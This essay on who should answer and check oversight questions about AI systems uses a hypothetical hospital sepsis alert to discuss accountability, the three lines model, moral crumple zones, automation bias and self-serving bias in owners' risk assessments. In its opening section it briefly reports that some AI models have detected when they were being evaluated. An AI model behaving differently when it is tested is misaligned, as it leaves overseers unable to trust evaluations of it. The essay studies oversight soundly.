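# Who should answer oversight questions about an AI system, and who should check the answers

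## Oversight questions and the people who answer them

Overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching how it behaves while people rely on it and stepping in when it goes wrong. Organisations do part of this work with software that counts errors and raises warnings. For the rest, they ask people questions, such as how often the system was wrong last month, whether anyone would notice if it failed, and who can switch it off. An oversight question is a question about an AI system's behaviour, risks or safeguards that someone must answer before or during the system's use. A law, a contract or the organisation's own rules may require the answer.

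*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means continually comparing a system's behaviour and outputs with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a legal standard. Intervening means responding to a risk that monitoring reveals by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision upwards or retraining the system. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Organisations sometimes give people responsibility without control, and Gaube and colleagues warn that this creates only an illusion of human control.

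Testing a system before its release does not remove the need to watch it afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, point out that testers mostly work in controlled settings, that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input, and that some models have detected when someone was evaluating them. The institute's staff held three workshops in 2025, reviewed 87 papers and sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring, each with its own question:

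- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operations: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to the people who use it, and of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations?
- Large-scale impact: does it promote human flourishing?

Software can supply much of the answer to the second question, since a program can log every outage. It cannot settle the last question or determine what "high quality" means on a hospital ward. Even the first question requires someone to state what the system's makers or buyers intended. Rao and colleagues list "Who Monitors?" among the open questions.

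### A hospital with a sepsis alert

A hypothetical 400-bed hospital has bought an AI sepsis alert from a software company. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection, and patients do better when doctors treat it early. Every hour, the alert reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record and computes a risk score. When the score passes a threshold, the alert messages the patient's nurse, who examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor.

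The head of clinical informatics, a physician who runs the hospital's clinical software, chose the product and is responsible for its results. An analyst on her team compiles monthly figures. The company's engineers trained the alert on records from other hospitals, which no one at this hospital has seen.

Gaube and colleagues discuss a similar case, an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. They separate the task layer (the tool, the radiologists who use it and the clinical protocols around them) from the oversight layer, where a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a model's accuracy. They also divide oversight by what the overseer looks at. In the sepsis alert example, a doctor who overrules a false alarm at the bedside is doing real-time oversight. An analyst who notices in March that missed cases have doubled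 since January, and asks the company to retrain the model, is doing systemic oversight. An officer who holds the company to the accuracy promised in its contract would be doing compliance oversight. The doctor knows the patient but not the monthly rate of missed cases, and the analyst is in the opposite position. Who can answer a question therefore depends a good deal on which layer it concerns.

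### A questionnaire from the UK government

The *AI Management Essentials tool*, which the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in draft in November 2024, is a useful example of written oversight questions. Its ten sections start with the organisation's record of its AI systems and end with the reporting of problems, covering fairness, risk assessment and data in between. Almost all the questions have tick-box answers, either "yes" and "no" or "for all", "for some" and "not for any".

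DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2024) recommended that the form go to one or more people with wide knowledge of the organisation's governance. A chief technology officer or a software engineer might answer the technical questions, and an AI ethics officer or a personnel manager might help. DSIT meant the tool to assess an organisation's processes, not its AI products, so a firm could in principle give a favourable answer to every question and still run a poor model. The tool was voluntary and carried no certificate, although DSIT planned to calculate a rating for each section from the firm's own answers.

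DSIT announced in *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026), its response to the consultation, that it would not publish a final version of the tool and would work on simpler guidance for smaller firms. Most of the 65 respondents had liked the idea, but respondents complained that some of the questions were subjective and that firms that buy AI from a supplier often cannot see how the supplier trained it. The invented hospital would have this problem with question 7.2, on whether the buyer has records of the full extent of the training data, because only the software company could answer it. Respondents also wanted some kind of audit to check the answers if the government ever made the form a condition of its contracts.

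### Fact, judgement and commitment

Some oversight questions are about facts, some call for a judgement and some call for a commitment. The complaint about subjective questions points to this difference, which the tick-boxes hide. A simple way to tell the three kinds apart is to imagine two people giving different answers and ask what would settle their disagreement.

A record or a measurement can settle a question of fact, but only after someone has defined the terms. DSIT's question 1.2 asks what share of an organisation's AI systems appear in its record, which anyone with access could count. "What was the error rate last month?" is also a question of fact. Suppose that 40 patients in the hospital developed sepsis last month, that the alert flagged 31 of them and missed 9, and that it also raised 219 alarms for patients who did not have sepsis. The alert missed 22.5 per cent of the cases,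 and about seven in eight of its alarms were false. Both figures are error rates, so a respondent could truthfully report only one of them. If 6 of the 31 flags arrived after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and the hospital decides that a late flag does not count, the misses rise from 9 to 15 and the rate to 37.5 per cent, even though nothing changed on the wards.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree on a question of judgement. Two doctors may accept every number above and still disagree on whether the remaining risk to patients is acceptable, because one gives more weight to the missed cases and the other to the nurses' time. The answer to DSIT's question 6.4, on whether training data is "adequately complete and representative", depends on what counts as adequate. For question 9.5, on whether the organisation responds to concerns in a timely manner, the department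 conceded that timeliness is subjective and suggested 72 hours as a rule of thumb. A number like that turns most of the judgement into a question of fact, although somebody still had to judge that 72 hours was the right number.

The third kind of question concerns what someone will do. "Who will stop the system if it fails?" requires a person to accept a task, so it can't be answered from records alone, and the answer proves good or bad only when the system fails. Until then, a checker can find out whether the person knows about the task, has the authority to carry it out and can be reached at any hour. DSIT came close to this kind of question in 5.5, on whether the organisation has defined conditions under which it would have to stop using a system, and in 9.3, on whether it has identified who will deal with concerns that staff escalate. But in both, the department asked only whether a commitment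 existed. A firm that ticks "yes" has not disclosed the conditions or the name, so nobody can later hold the firm to them.

### The roles

The system owner is the person or team responsible for building or running the system and for its results. In the hospital, this is the head of clinical informatics. Operators use the system daily; here they are the nurses and doctors who receive the alerts. The respondent is whoever answers an oversight question, and may or may not be the owner. Suppose the hospital's board wants to know how many cases the alert missed. If the head of clinical informatics gets the figure from her analyst and sends it to the board in her own name, she is the respondent, but if the analyst sends the board the same figure himself, he is the respondent.

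A reviewer is anyone, inside or outside the organisation, who checks someone else's answer. An auditor is a reviewer who checks answers and practices against stated criteria and issues a formal conclusion. A regulator is a public authority that enforces rules on the hospital or the company that made the alert, and can usually demand answers and punish false ones. People move between these roles as the questions change. The hospital's risk manager is a reviewer when she checks the analyst's figures, and a respondent when the board asks how she checked them.

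Accountability links the roles. It is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Independence is a reviewer's freedom from interests, relationships and pressures that could bias their judgement, and it comes in degrees.

### The three lines model

Large organisations already have a common way of dividing such work, called the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, introduced it in 2013 as the "three lines of defense" and revised it in 2020. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, a new version replaced it on July 8, 2026. The first line is the managers who own a risk and run the processes and controls around it. The second line is specialists in fields such as risk or compliance, who support and challenge the first line. The third line is internal audit, which takes no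 part in management's decisions and gives independent assurance (a statement, measured against set criteria, meant to raise other people's confidence).

People in the first and second lines belong to management, which reports to the governing body, usually a board. The head of internal audit reports to the board directly. In the version that the 2026 text replaced, the IIA specified that the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and meets her without management present. A chief risk officer may also have a direct line to the board, and some regulators insist on one. Even then, according to the IIA, the second line is never fully independent of management, because its advice is part of how management decides. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new text keeps this core structure, including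 internal audit's reporting line to the board.

Jonas Schuett applied the model to AI in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), arguing that it is often unclear who in an organisation is responsible for managing AI risk and that a clear division of roles could expose risks that nobody covers. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) assigns the three lines in a company that provides AI to the department that develops and operates the system, the risk management department and internal audit, in that order. In the hospital, the head of clinical informatics and the ward managers form the first line, the clinical risk department the second and the internal auditors the third. The regulator and any outside auditor are outside all three lines.

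The boundaries between the lines are less clear than this suggests. The commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, complains that the 2026 definition of the second line covers almost anybody. An information security team does first-line work when it designs and runs controls, but it also monitors and challenges other departments, which is second-line work. Marks doubts that the model now changes any decision a board would make. That seems too harsh for the third line, which has a definite reporting rule, but he has a point about the second. The hospital's analyst monitors the alert's performance, which sounds like second-line work, but he works for the person who owns the alert, so the board could not tell from his job title how to treat his figures.

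### Self-assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

Self-assessment, evaluation, verification and audit mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. In a self-assessment, the people who own a system assess its risks. An evaluation is a test or measurement of the system itself, and anyone with access can carry one out, including the owner. Verification means checking the evidence behind a claim somebody has already made. In an audit, a reviewer compares answers and practices with criteria fixed beforehand and issues a formal conclusion.

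The hospital could do all four kinds of check in one year. The head of clinical informatics fills in a risk form about the alert (self-assessment). Her analyst runs the alert over last year's records and counts the cases it would have missed (evaluation). The risk department checks the reported number of misses against fifty patient files (verification). Internal audit compares the whole arrangement with the hospital's written policy on clinical software and reports its conclusion to the board (audit).

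Sources use these terms differently. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), treats audits as one type of independent evaluation and describes self-assessments as often the starting point for the independent work. Its list of questions for an AI audit covers the kinds distinguished above. An auditor can verify whether a system performs as its maker claims, but has to judge whether somebody has reduced the risks "to a sufficient degree", and takes on more responsibility by signing off on that judgement. One group that commented to NTIA thought that audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions if auditors could face liability for false assurance. An auditor who faced that liability would readily confirm that the hospital reviews its missed cases every month, but would be slower to confirm that the number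 of misses is tolerable.

### Five questions about the alert

The board of the invented hospital might put the following questions. For each of them several people could give an answer.

| Question | Kind | People who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many patients with sepsis did the alert miss last month? | Fact | The analyst; the head of clinical informatics; the risk department, from patient files |
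| Do nurses act on the alerts they receive? | Fact | The nurses; the ward managers; the analyst, from the message log |
| If the alert stopped working tonight, would anyone notice before morning? | Judgement | The night nurses; the hospital's IT staff; the software company's engineers |
| Is the remaining risk to patients acceptable? | Judgement | The head of clinical informatics; the risk manager; the medical director; the board itself |
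| Who will switch the alert off if it goes wrong, and on what sign? | Commitment | The head of clinical informatics; the medical director; the IT manager on call |

People listed in the same row would not always agree. On the second question, the log may show that nurses opened nine alerts in ten within five minutes, while the nurses report that they open them to clear the screen. The third question is a matter of judgement only until someone tests it. The hospital could switch the alert off one night, with extra doctors on the wards, and measure how long it takes for someone to call.

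## What it means to be accountable for an answer

Suppose the hospital's analyst tells the board that the sepsis alert missed nine patients last month. Whether he is accountable for that figure depends on what the board can do next. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor owes the forum an explanation, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences as a result. A forum can be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or an audit office. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition fits a hospital just as well.

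If the analyst emails his figure to the board and hears nothing more, he has only supplied information. He is accountable if the board can call him in, ask why he counted six late flags as successes, and reject the figure. Scholars disagree over whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences or only reporting and debate. Bovens includes possible consequences because they distinguish holding someone to account from a non-committal exchange of information. He uses "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because a forum can also reward an actor, and some forums cannot punish anyone. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and suggest improvements, but usually relies on parliament to press for them. Similarly, the hospital's internal auditors can't dismiss the analyst or replace the alert, but they report to a board that can.

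### Tasks, liability, blame and transparency

Being accountable for a task is different from doing it. The nurses respond to the alerts, but the ward manager may have to explain to the board why they took forty minutes to respond.

Legal liability is narrower than accountability. Courts are one of five types of forum that Bovens lists, along with political forums, administrative ones such as auditors and inspectors, professional bodies, and the groups that an organisation serves. A company can owe damages for a faulty product without anybody having to justify a decision. The analyst can also face hard questions from his board over a figure that no court would look at.

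Blame is a judgement that someone is at fault, and people can make it without hearing from that person first. In an accountability relationship, the explanation comes before the verdict, and the verdict may be favourable. Transparency does not require a forum. If the hospital posted its missed cases on its website every month, anyone could read them, but nobody would have a duty to defend them to anyone in particular. Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite of accountability because a forum needs information.

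He also separates accountability from control, which includes the orders, budgets and incentives that steer people before they act. Accountability concerns what someone has already done, but it still affects what people do next because they expect to be questioned.

Different forums ask different questions, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. The board wants to know whether the alert catches sepsis. A medical disciplinary tribunal would ask whether the head of clinical informatics, a physician, met her profession's standards. A patient's family may want to know why nobody told them about the software. An answer that satisfies one of these forums may be useless to another, so a respondent needs to know whom she is answering.

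### When it is fair to hold someone to account

A board can question and punish a person who never had a chance to do better. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to recognise such cases. They argue that a person who supervises an AI system can reduce its risks only if he or she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
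- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which action would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to do what the role requires.

A stop button gives its user causal power only if it works, but the user still has that power even if they are very reluctant to press it because it would halt a whole production line. Epistemic access requires only enough knowledge to achieve the aim. People lose self-control when they are exhausted, or when the job is so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders, as it might while monitoring a fleet of self-driving cars when nothing happens. Sterz and colleagues illustrate unfitting intentions with a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

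On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who also has fitting intentions is effective. The racist overseer is therefore fully responsible but useless as a safeguard. A willing night nurse who can't stop the alert is also useless as a safeguard, but she isn't responsible. So it is fair to hold someone to account if they have power, knowledge and self-control, but the arrangement protects people only if that person also has the right motives.

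Sterz and colleagues leave time off the list because they treat a shortage of it as something that undermines the other conditions. An overseer with a few seconds to react cannot find out what is happening, and she may not reach the override button if the chance to use it lasts only an instant. People who answer written questions run short of days rather than seconds. At twenty minutes per file, the analyst needs more than thirteen hours to check the files of all 40 patients who had sepsis. If a board asks on Monday afternoon for an answer by Tuesday morning, the analyst will only have time to report what is in the message log.

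Gaube and colleagues break the ability to intervene into more parts. They ask whether a person has the authority, skill and willingness to act and understands the situation, and whether several overseers can coordinate. They also ask whether the action is feasible at that moment and what its downsides would be. In the hospital, the IT manager on call may have the password that disables the alert but not know what a missed case of sepsis looks like, while the night nurse knows what one looks like but has no password. Neither alone is a good answer when the board asks who will switch off the alert.

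Both frameworks are about people who supervise a running system, but a respondent does not always need power over it. To be accountable for a fact, such as last month's misses, the analyst must be able to open the records, correct the draft and refuse to send a figure he doesn't believe. Someone who promises to stop the alert needs control of the alert. Someone who declares the remaining risk acceptable should be able to reduce or reject it, since otherwise the declaration changes nothing.

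People seem to feel the difference themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The experiment measured what people felt, so it doesn't settle what they deserve. But it fits Cummings's warning, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, that software could erode accountability by weakening its users' sense of moral agency. A nurse who sees herself as following the alert's instructions is unlikely to prepare her own explanation.

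Ensuring that overseers have the right motives is harder than giving them access to a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of oversight jobs. It says designers may be unable to stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must hire the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If she can correct it only by interviewing people the software ranks lower, she has a reason to leave the ranking as it is.

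### The nearest human takes the blame

Many organisations meet the demand for accountability by naming a human in the loop, a person whose approval or intervention is part of how the system operates. One objection is that this person ends up as a scapegoat. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator with limited control to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. The operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

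One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had more than enough causal power but almost no epistemic access.

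Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them had raised the nose when he should have lowered it. American news reports focused on the crew's confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors on that model. Elish partly attributes this focus to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

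The operator is not always blamed for an accident. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer even though technicians had typed the commands. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault. By contrast, days after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that he might seek charges against the safety driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, that Uber had disabled the automatic brakes, and that the driver had not braked in time.

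This contrast suggests one reply to the objection. The operators in Elish's cases were blamed before anyone had heard an explanation, whereas a forum of the kind Bovens describes has to hear one first. Elish also accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since nobody can usefully punish a machine. She complains that "human error" usually refers to operators and seldom to the people who designed the system. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, as Sterz and colleagues stress, so the hospital can name the nurse, the head of clinical informatics and the software company, each for what he or she controls. But the hospital chooses the names and has an interest in choosing people it can easily do without, which weakens this reply. Before accepting a name, a board would therefore do well to ask about the person's power, knowledge and time.

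### People who cannot do what the policy asks

Ben Green makes a more radical objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to perform the required oversight. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful tool by saying that a human will check it, then blame the human when the tool fails. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to use a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because the judge kept the final say. When police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed sloppy detective work.

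Sterz and colleagues summarise the evidence behind the pessimism. People either trust automated outputs too much and miss errors, or trust themselves too much and override correct outputs. Developers also build many of these systems to outperform human experts, yet organisations then ask the same experts to supervise them. Working conditions make supervision harder. In Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green observes that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule. At the invented hospital, a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would have been right seven times in eight.

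The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion implies. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught automated systems' errors. They also cite a method of dividing work between software and a human that raised accuracy on certain tasks. In this method, the software offers a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a guaranteed probability. If the set has one member, the software decides, and if it has several, a human chooses among them. Green argues that such benefits are inconsistent, so before an agency relies on people for a particular kind of oversight, it should have to produce evidence that they can perform it. He also wants the public to review and approve the agency's justification in advance.

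That proposal makes the agency an actor and the public a forum. Green's argument is therefore a reason not to rely on a front-line human as the safeguard, but it is compatible with the idea that those who chose the system should answer for it. It also gives an organisation a way to investigate the dispute in any given case. The hospital could show its nurses twenty old cases in which the alert's score was wrong and count how many they notice. If they notice four, the board should stop listing the nurses as a protection against the alert's mistakes.

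### Many hands

Moving the duty to answer up the hierarchy is also difficult because so many officials contribute to a decision that an outsider can't tell who is responsible for what. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in 1980. Bovens adds that it produces an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions", in which people adopt the practices they find, contribute some of their own, and often leave before anyone can see whether these worked.

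Many people also had a part in the alert and the response to it. The company's engineers chose the training data, the head of clinical informatics chose the product, a committee set the threshold, the ward managers wrote the rule for responding, and a nurse responded. After a death, each of them could truthfully describe their own part as small. Bovens sets out four strategies a forum can use to deal with this problem.

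| Strategy | Who answers in the hospital | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate | The hospital as a legal body | The people who made the decision may feel nothing |
| Hierarchical | The chief executive, who then questions those below | The person at the top may have had little to do with it |
| Collective | Any member, for the whole | It ignores large differences in what people did |
| Individual | Each person, for his or her own contribution | Someone has to reconstruct the contributions |

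Bovens considers the individual strategy the most morally adequate, and medical tribunals already use it when they examine one doctor's part in an error. Courts often prefer the corporate strategy because it doesn't require them to reconstruct who did what. A board can combine the two strategies by making one person answer for the alert as a whole while keeping records of who made each decision.

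### Whether accountability improves judgement

Even a fair arrangement might do little to improve the answers. The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that the effect of accountability depends on how it is set up. People think more carefully and self-critically when they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if they will be judged on how they reached the decision and not only on how it turned out. Someone who knows the audience's view can simply adopt it, as an analyst might if the chief executive opens the meeting by saying how pleased she is with the alert. Someone who learns only afterwards that they must justify a decision tends to defend what they have already decided.

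Other researchers have asked whether accountability reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of searching for information oneself. The bias causes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow the aid despite available information that contradicts it. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996), Burdick, Skitka and colleagues tested social accountability as a remedy on two groups of subjects. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick followed up with *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), in which participants did a simulated flight task with an imperfect automated aid and were held accountable for different things. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. Wilkins,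 in a thesis on accountability and automation, counts the study among those in which accountability improved performance.

The results were less encouraging for professional pilots. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error, imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever condition they were in, were more likely to check the automation against other instruments and made fewer errors. But the researchers found this pattern only when they looked back through the data, and it may just show that careful people both feel accountable and check. An experimenter's instruction may also add little for pilots who already answer for their flying every working day. If so, the same might be true of nurses and doctors. All of these studies used the cockpit aids of the 1990s,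 and it is uncertain whether their results carry over to current AI systems, which can give fluent reasons for a wrong answer.

Having to explain decisions can also make them worse. Sterz and colleagues describe overseers who must file a report whenever they override a system. An overseer who suspects an error but cannot explain why may then let the output stand. If the hospital's nurses had to justify every alert they dismissed but none that they followed, they would call doctors to more patients who did not need one. Asking nurses to justify a random sample of both dismissed and followed alerts would remove the incentive.

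### Three hard cases

**A junior employee signs.** A regulator asks the hospital about the alert. The head of clinical informatics drafts most of the answer, the software company adds a paragraph on its training data, and a junior compliance assistant signs because the form is due on Friday. This arrangement has an actor, a forum, a duty and possible consequences, but an accountable actor explains her own conduct, and the assistant only signed. She can't justify the miss rate or the choice of data, and if the regulator punishes her for either, she becomes a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for other people's decisions. The regulator could fairly ask why she signed without checking, as long as she had time to check and could have refused without endangering her job. For the rest, it needs to question the people who wrote the answer. The form could show who wrote each part, so that the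 assistant vouches only for having collected them.

Suppose the seven members of a clinical software committee jointly sign a statement that the alert's remaining risk is acceptable. Bovens thinks collective accountability suits small bodies of equals, such as a cabinet, but objects that elsewhere it treats the director who ordered a fraud like the statistician who processed the data. The committee might qualify as a small body of equals, but its members know different things. The pharmacist understands the antibiotics and the IT manager understands the outages, and perhaps no member could defend the whole statement. Gaube and colleagues found a risk of diffused responsibility with only two designated overseers in a hiring case, so seven signatures may well provide less accountability than one. The board could require a chair who answers for the committee, and minutes that record who relied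 on what and who disagreed. If the pharmacist voted against the statement, her reasons are probably what the board most needs to hear.

**The owner has left.** In March the head of clinical informatics reported a low miss rate and promised to switch the alert off if it missed more than one case in four. She left in June. In September the auditors discovered that her figure omitted weekends. Accountability covers past actions, so her resignation doesn't cancel it, but the board can no longer summon her or do much to penalise her. A court still could, and so could a medical tribunal, because she is a physician. An analyst with no professional body would be harder to hold to account. The hospital remains answerable as an organisation.

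Her successor cannot justify a figure he didn't produce, but he can explain whether he checked it and why he kept relying on it. If he has the old records, he can also recalculate the rate. He cannot give her reasons for judging the risk acceptable unless she wrote them down. Her promise to switch off the alert lapsed the day she left, even if her name is still in the file. The board has no answer to that question until her successor makes the promise himself.

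## Should the system owner assess the system's risks?

The hospital's former head of clinical informatics, who left in June, chose the sepsis alert, ran it, reported its miss rate and judged its remaining risk acceptable. Her successor now owns the alert, and the board must decide whether he should fill in the next risk assessment himself. That decision involves two questions that are easily confused: who should examine the alert for risks, and whose verdict on those risks should count.

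### What speaks for the owner

The owner usually knows the system best. NTIA lists access to relevant material among the advantages of self-assessment, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of AI companies, stresses how well internal teams know their systems and how they were developed. The hospital's analyst may know, for instance, that the laboratory runs a reduced service on Sundays, so the alert scores some patients on Saturday's blood results. An outsider probably wouldn't think to ask about this. But the owner doesn't know everything, whether that is the hospital, which hasn't seen the records used to train the alert, or the company, which has no experience of the hospital's patients. The owner can also share facts with others. The analyst could tell the risk manager about the Sunday laboratory in a note that takes five minutes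 to write. A feel for which odd results matter is harder to pass on because it comes from months of working with a system, and that is a good reason to keep the owner involved.

Managers also argue that whoever owns a risk should have to assess it, as in the three lines model. A person who has to write down how patients could come to harm may well reconsider the alert's threshold, and it would be odd to hold her accountable for a risk that another department had assessed. But "own" is misleading, because in management the owner of a risk is the person who must deal with it, and usually other people would suffer from it. If the alert misses a case, the head of clinical informatics may lose some standing, but the patient may die. Someone who bears little of the harm can assess a risk honestly and still accept more of it than the patients would.

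Outside review takes time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a risk report, and the report may describe the company's models as they stood 30 days before publication. The commentator thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such a delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few outside organisations can do this work. These objections are weaker for the hospital, where the alert changes a few times a year. A reviewer doesn't have to be an outsider, so the risk manager, who works in the same building, could check the owner's assessment. The hospital could also let the owner approve small changes, such as a new layout for the message, but require someone else to review a new threshold before it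 takes effect.

An owner who no longer assesses risks may also stop learning about them. He might send his figures to the risk department and treat the rating as its responsibility. NTIA expects internal evaluations to improve how organisations manage AI risks, but adds that the effect depends on how the results reach the rest of the organisation and how much management cares. A software trade association told the agency that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. That is plausible, although the association's members have an interest in the matter because they would have to publish. Neither point requires the owner's assessment to be final, since he can learn from making it even if someone else makes the final judgement.

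### What the owner stands to gain

The system's owner usually benefits from a favourable answer. The former head of clinical informatics had persuaded the hospital to buy the alert, and a poor rating would have made her look careless. One commenter told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software is "a clear conflict of interest".

A conflict of interest can distort an answer with or without the respondent's knowledge. The miss rate she reported in March left out weekends. She may have known that the alert did worse at weekends and dropped them to improve the figure. A hospital can fight such deliberate understatement with records, penalties and protection for staff who speak up. Or she may have dropped them because the weekend records were messy, seen a result close to what she expected and looked no further. Had the result been bad, she would probably have gone back to the data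 and found the gap. Threatening to punish liars does little against this unconscious bias, because she would have believed her figure. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process moral seduction and use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### Experiments on self-serving judgement

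Psychologists and economists have produced this second kind of distortion in the laboratory. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a $100,000 lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Both students in a pair read the same 27-page file, knew the other had read it, and could earn a reward by guessing what a judge had awarded after reading it. In the 26 pairs that received no further instruction, the plaintiffs guessed on average $21,783 more than the defendants. Nine of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in simulated legal fees.

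The students in the other 23 pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their average gap was $4,676, and only one pair failed to settle. In the team's earlier work, telling people about the bias had made no difference, because they expected to find it in their opponents but not in themselves. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively. They also found a self-serving bias in negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

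Students in a negotiation class are not engineers or doctors, and people are more likely to take sides in a lawsuit than when filling in a risk form. However, earlier research summarised by Stark and Milyavsky found that lawyers, despite their professional training, are also prone to overconfidence and self-serving judgements of fairness once they represent a side.

Auditors, unlike lawyers, are supposed to be neutral. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, recruited 139 of them from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five borderline cases and decided whether a company's accounts complied with the rules. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved 29 per cent of the accounts and the second 21 per cent.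 This difference is modest, and the auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference in valuations was not statistically significant. However, the manipulation was also weak, because it consisted of a line in a questionnaire about an imaginary client, and the participants had just signed a consent form entitled "Auditor independence and bias".

Two further experiments, with 112 paid volunteers each, show how hard it is to step out of a role. In groups of four, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated over a company. The advisers then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They could earn an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. In the first experiment, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers'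 advisers believed their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure. It made no significant difference whether advisers received a flat fee, a share of the result or the hope of future business.

In the second, the buyers and sellers, who resemble a system owner more closely than the advisers do, also gave private estimates. They did no better than the advisers. The buyers' estimates averaged $11 million and the sellers' averaged $18.4 million. These results suggest that removing the owner's bonus or asking him to be objective would not be enough to get the hospital an impartial assessment from him. They don't show that large bonuses are harmless, because the sums at stake were tiny.

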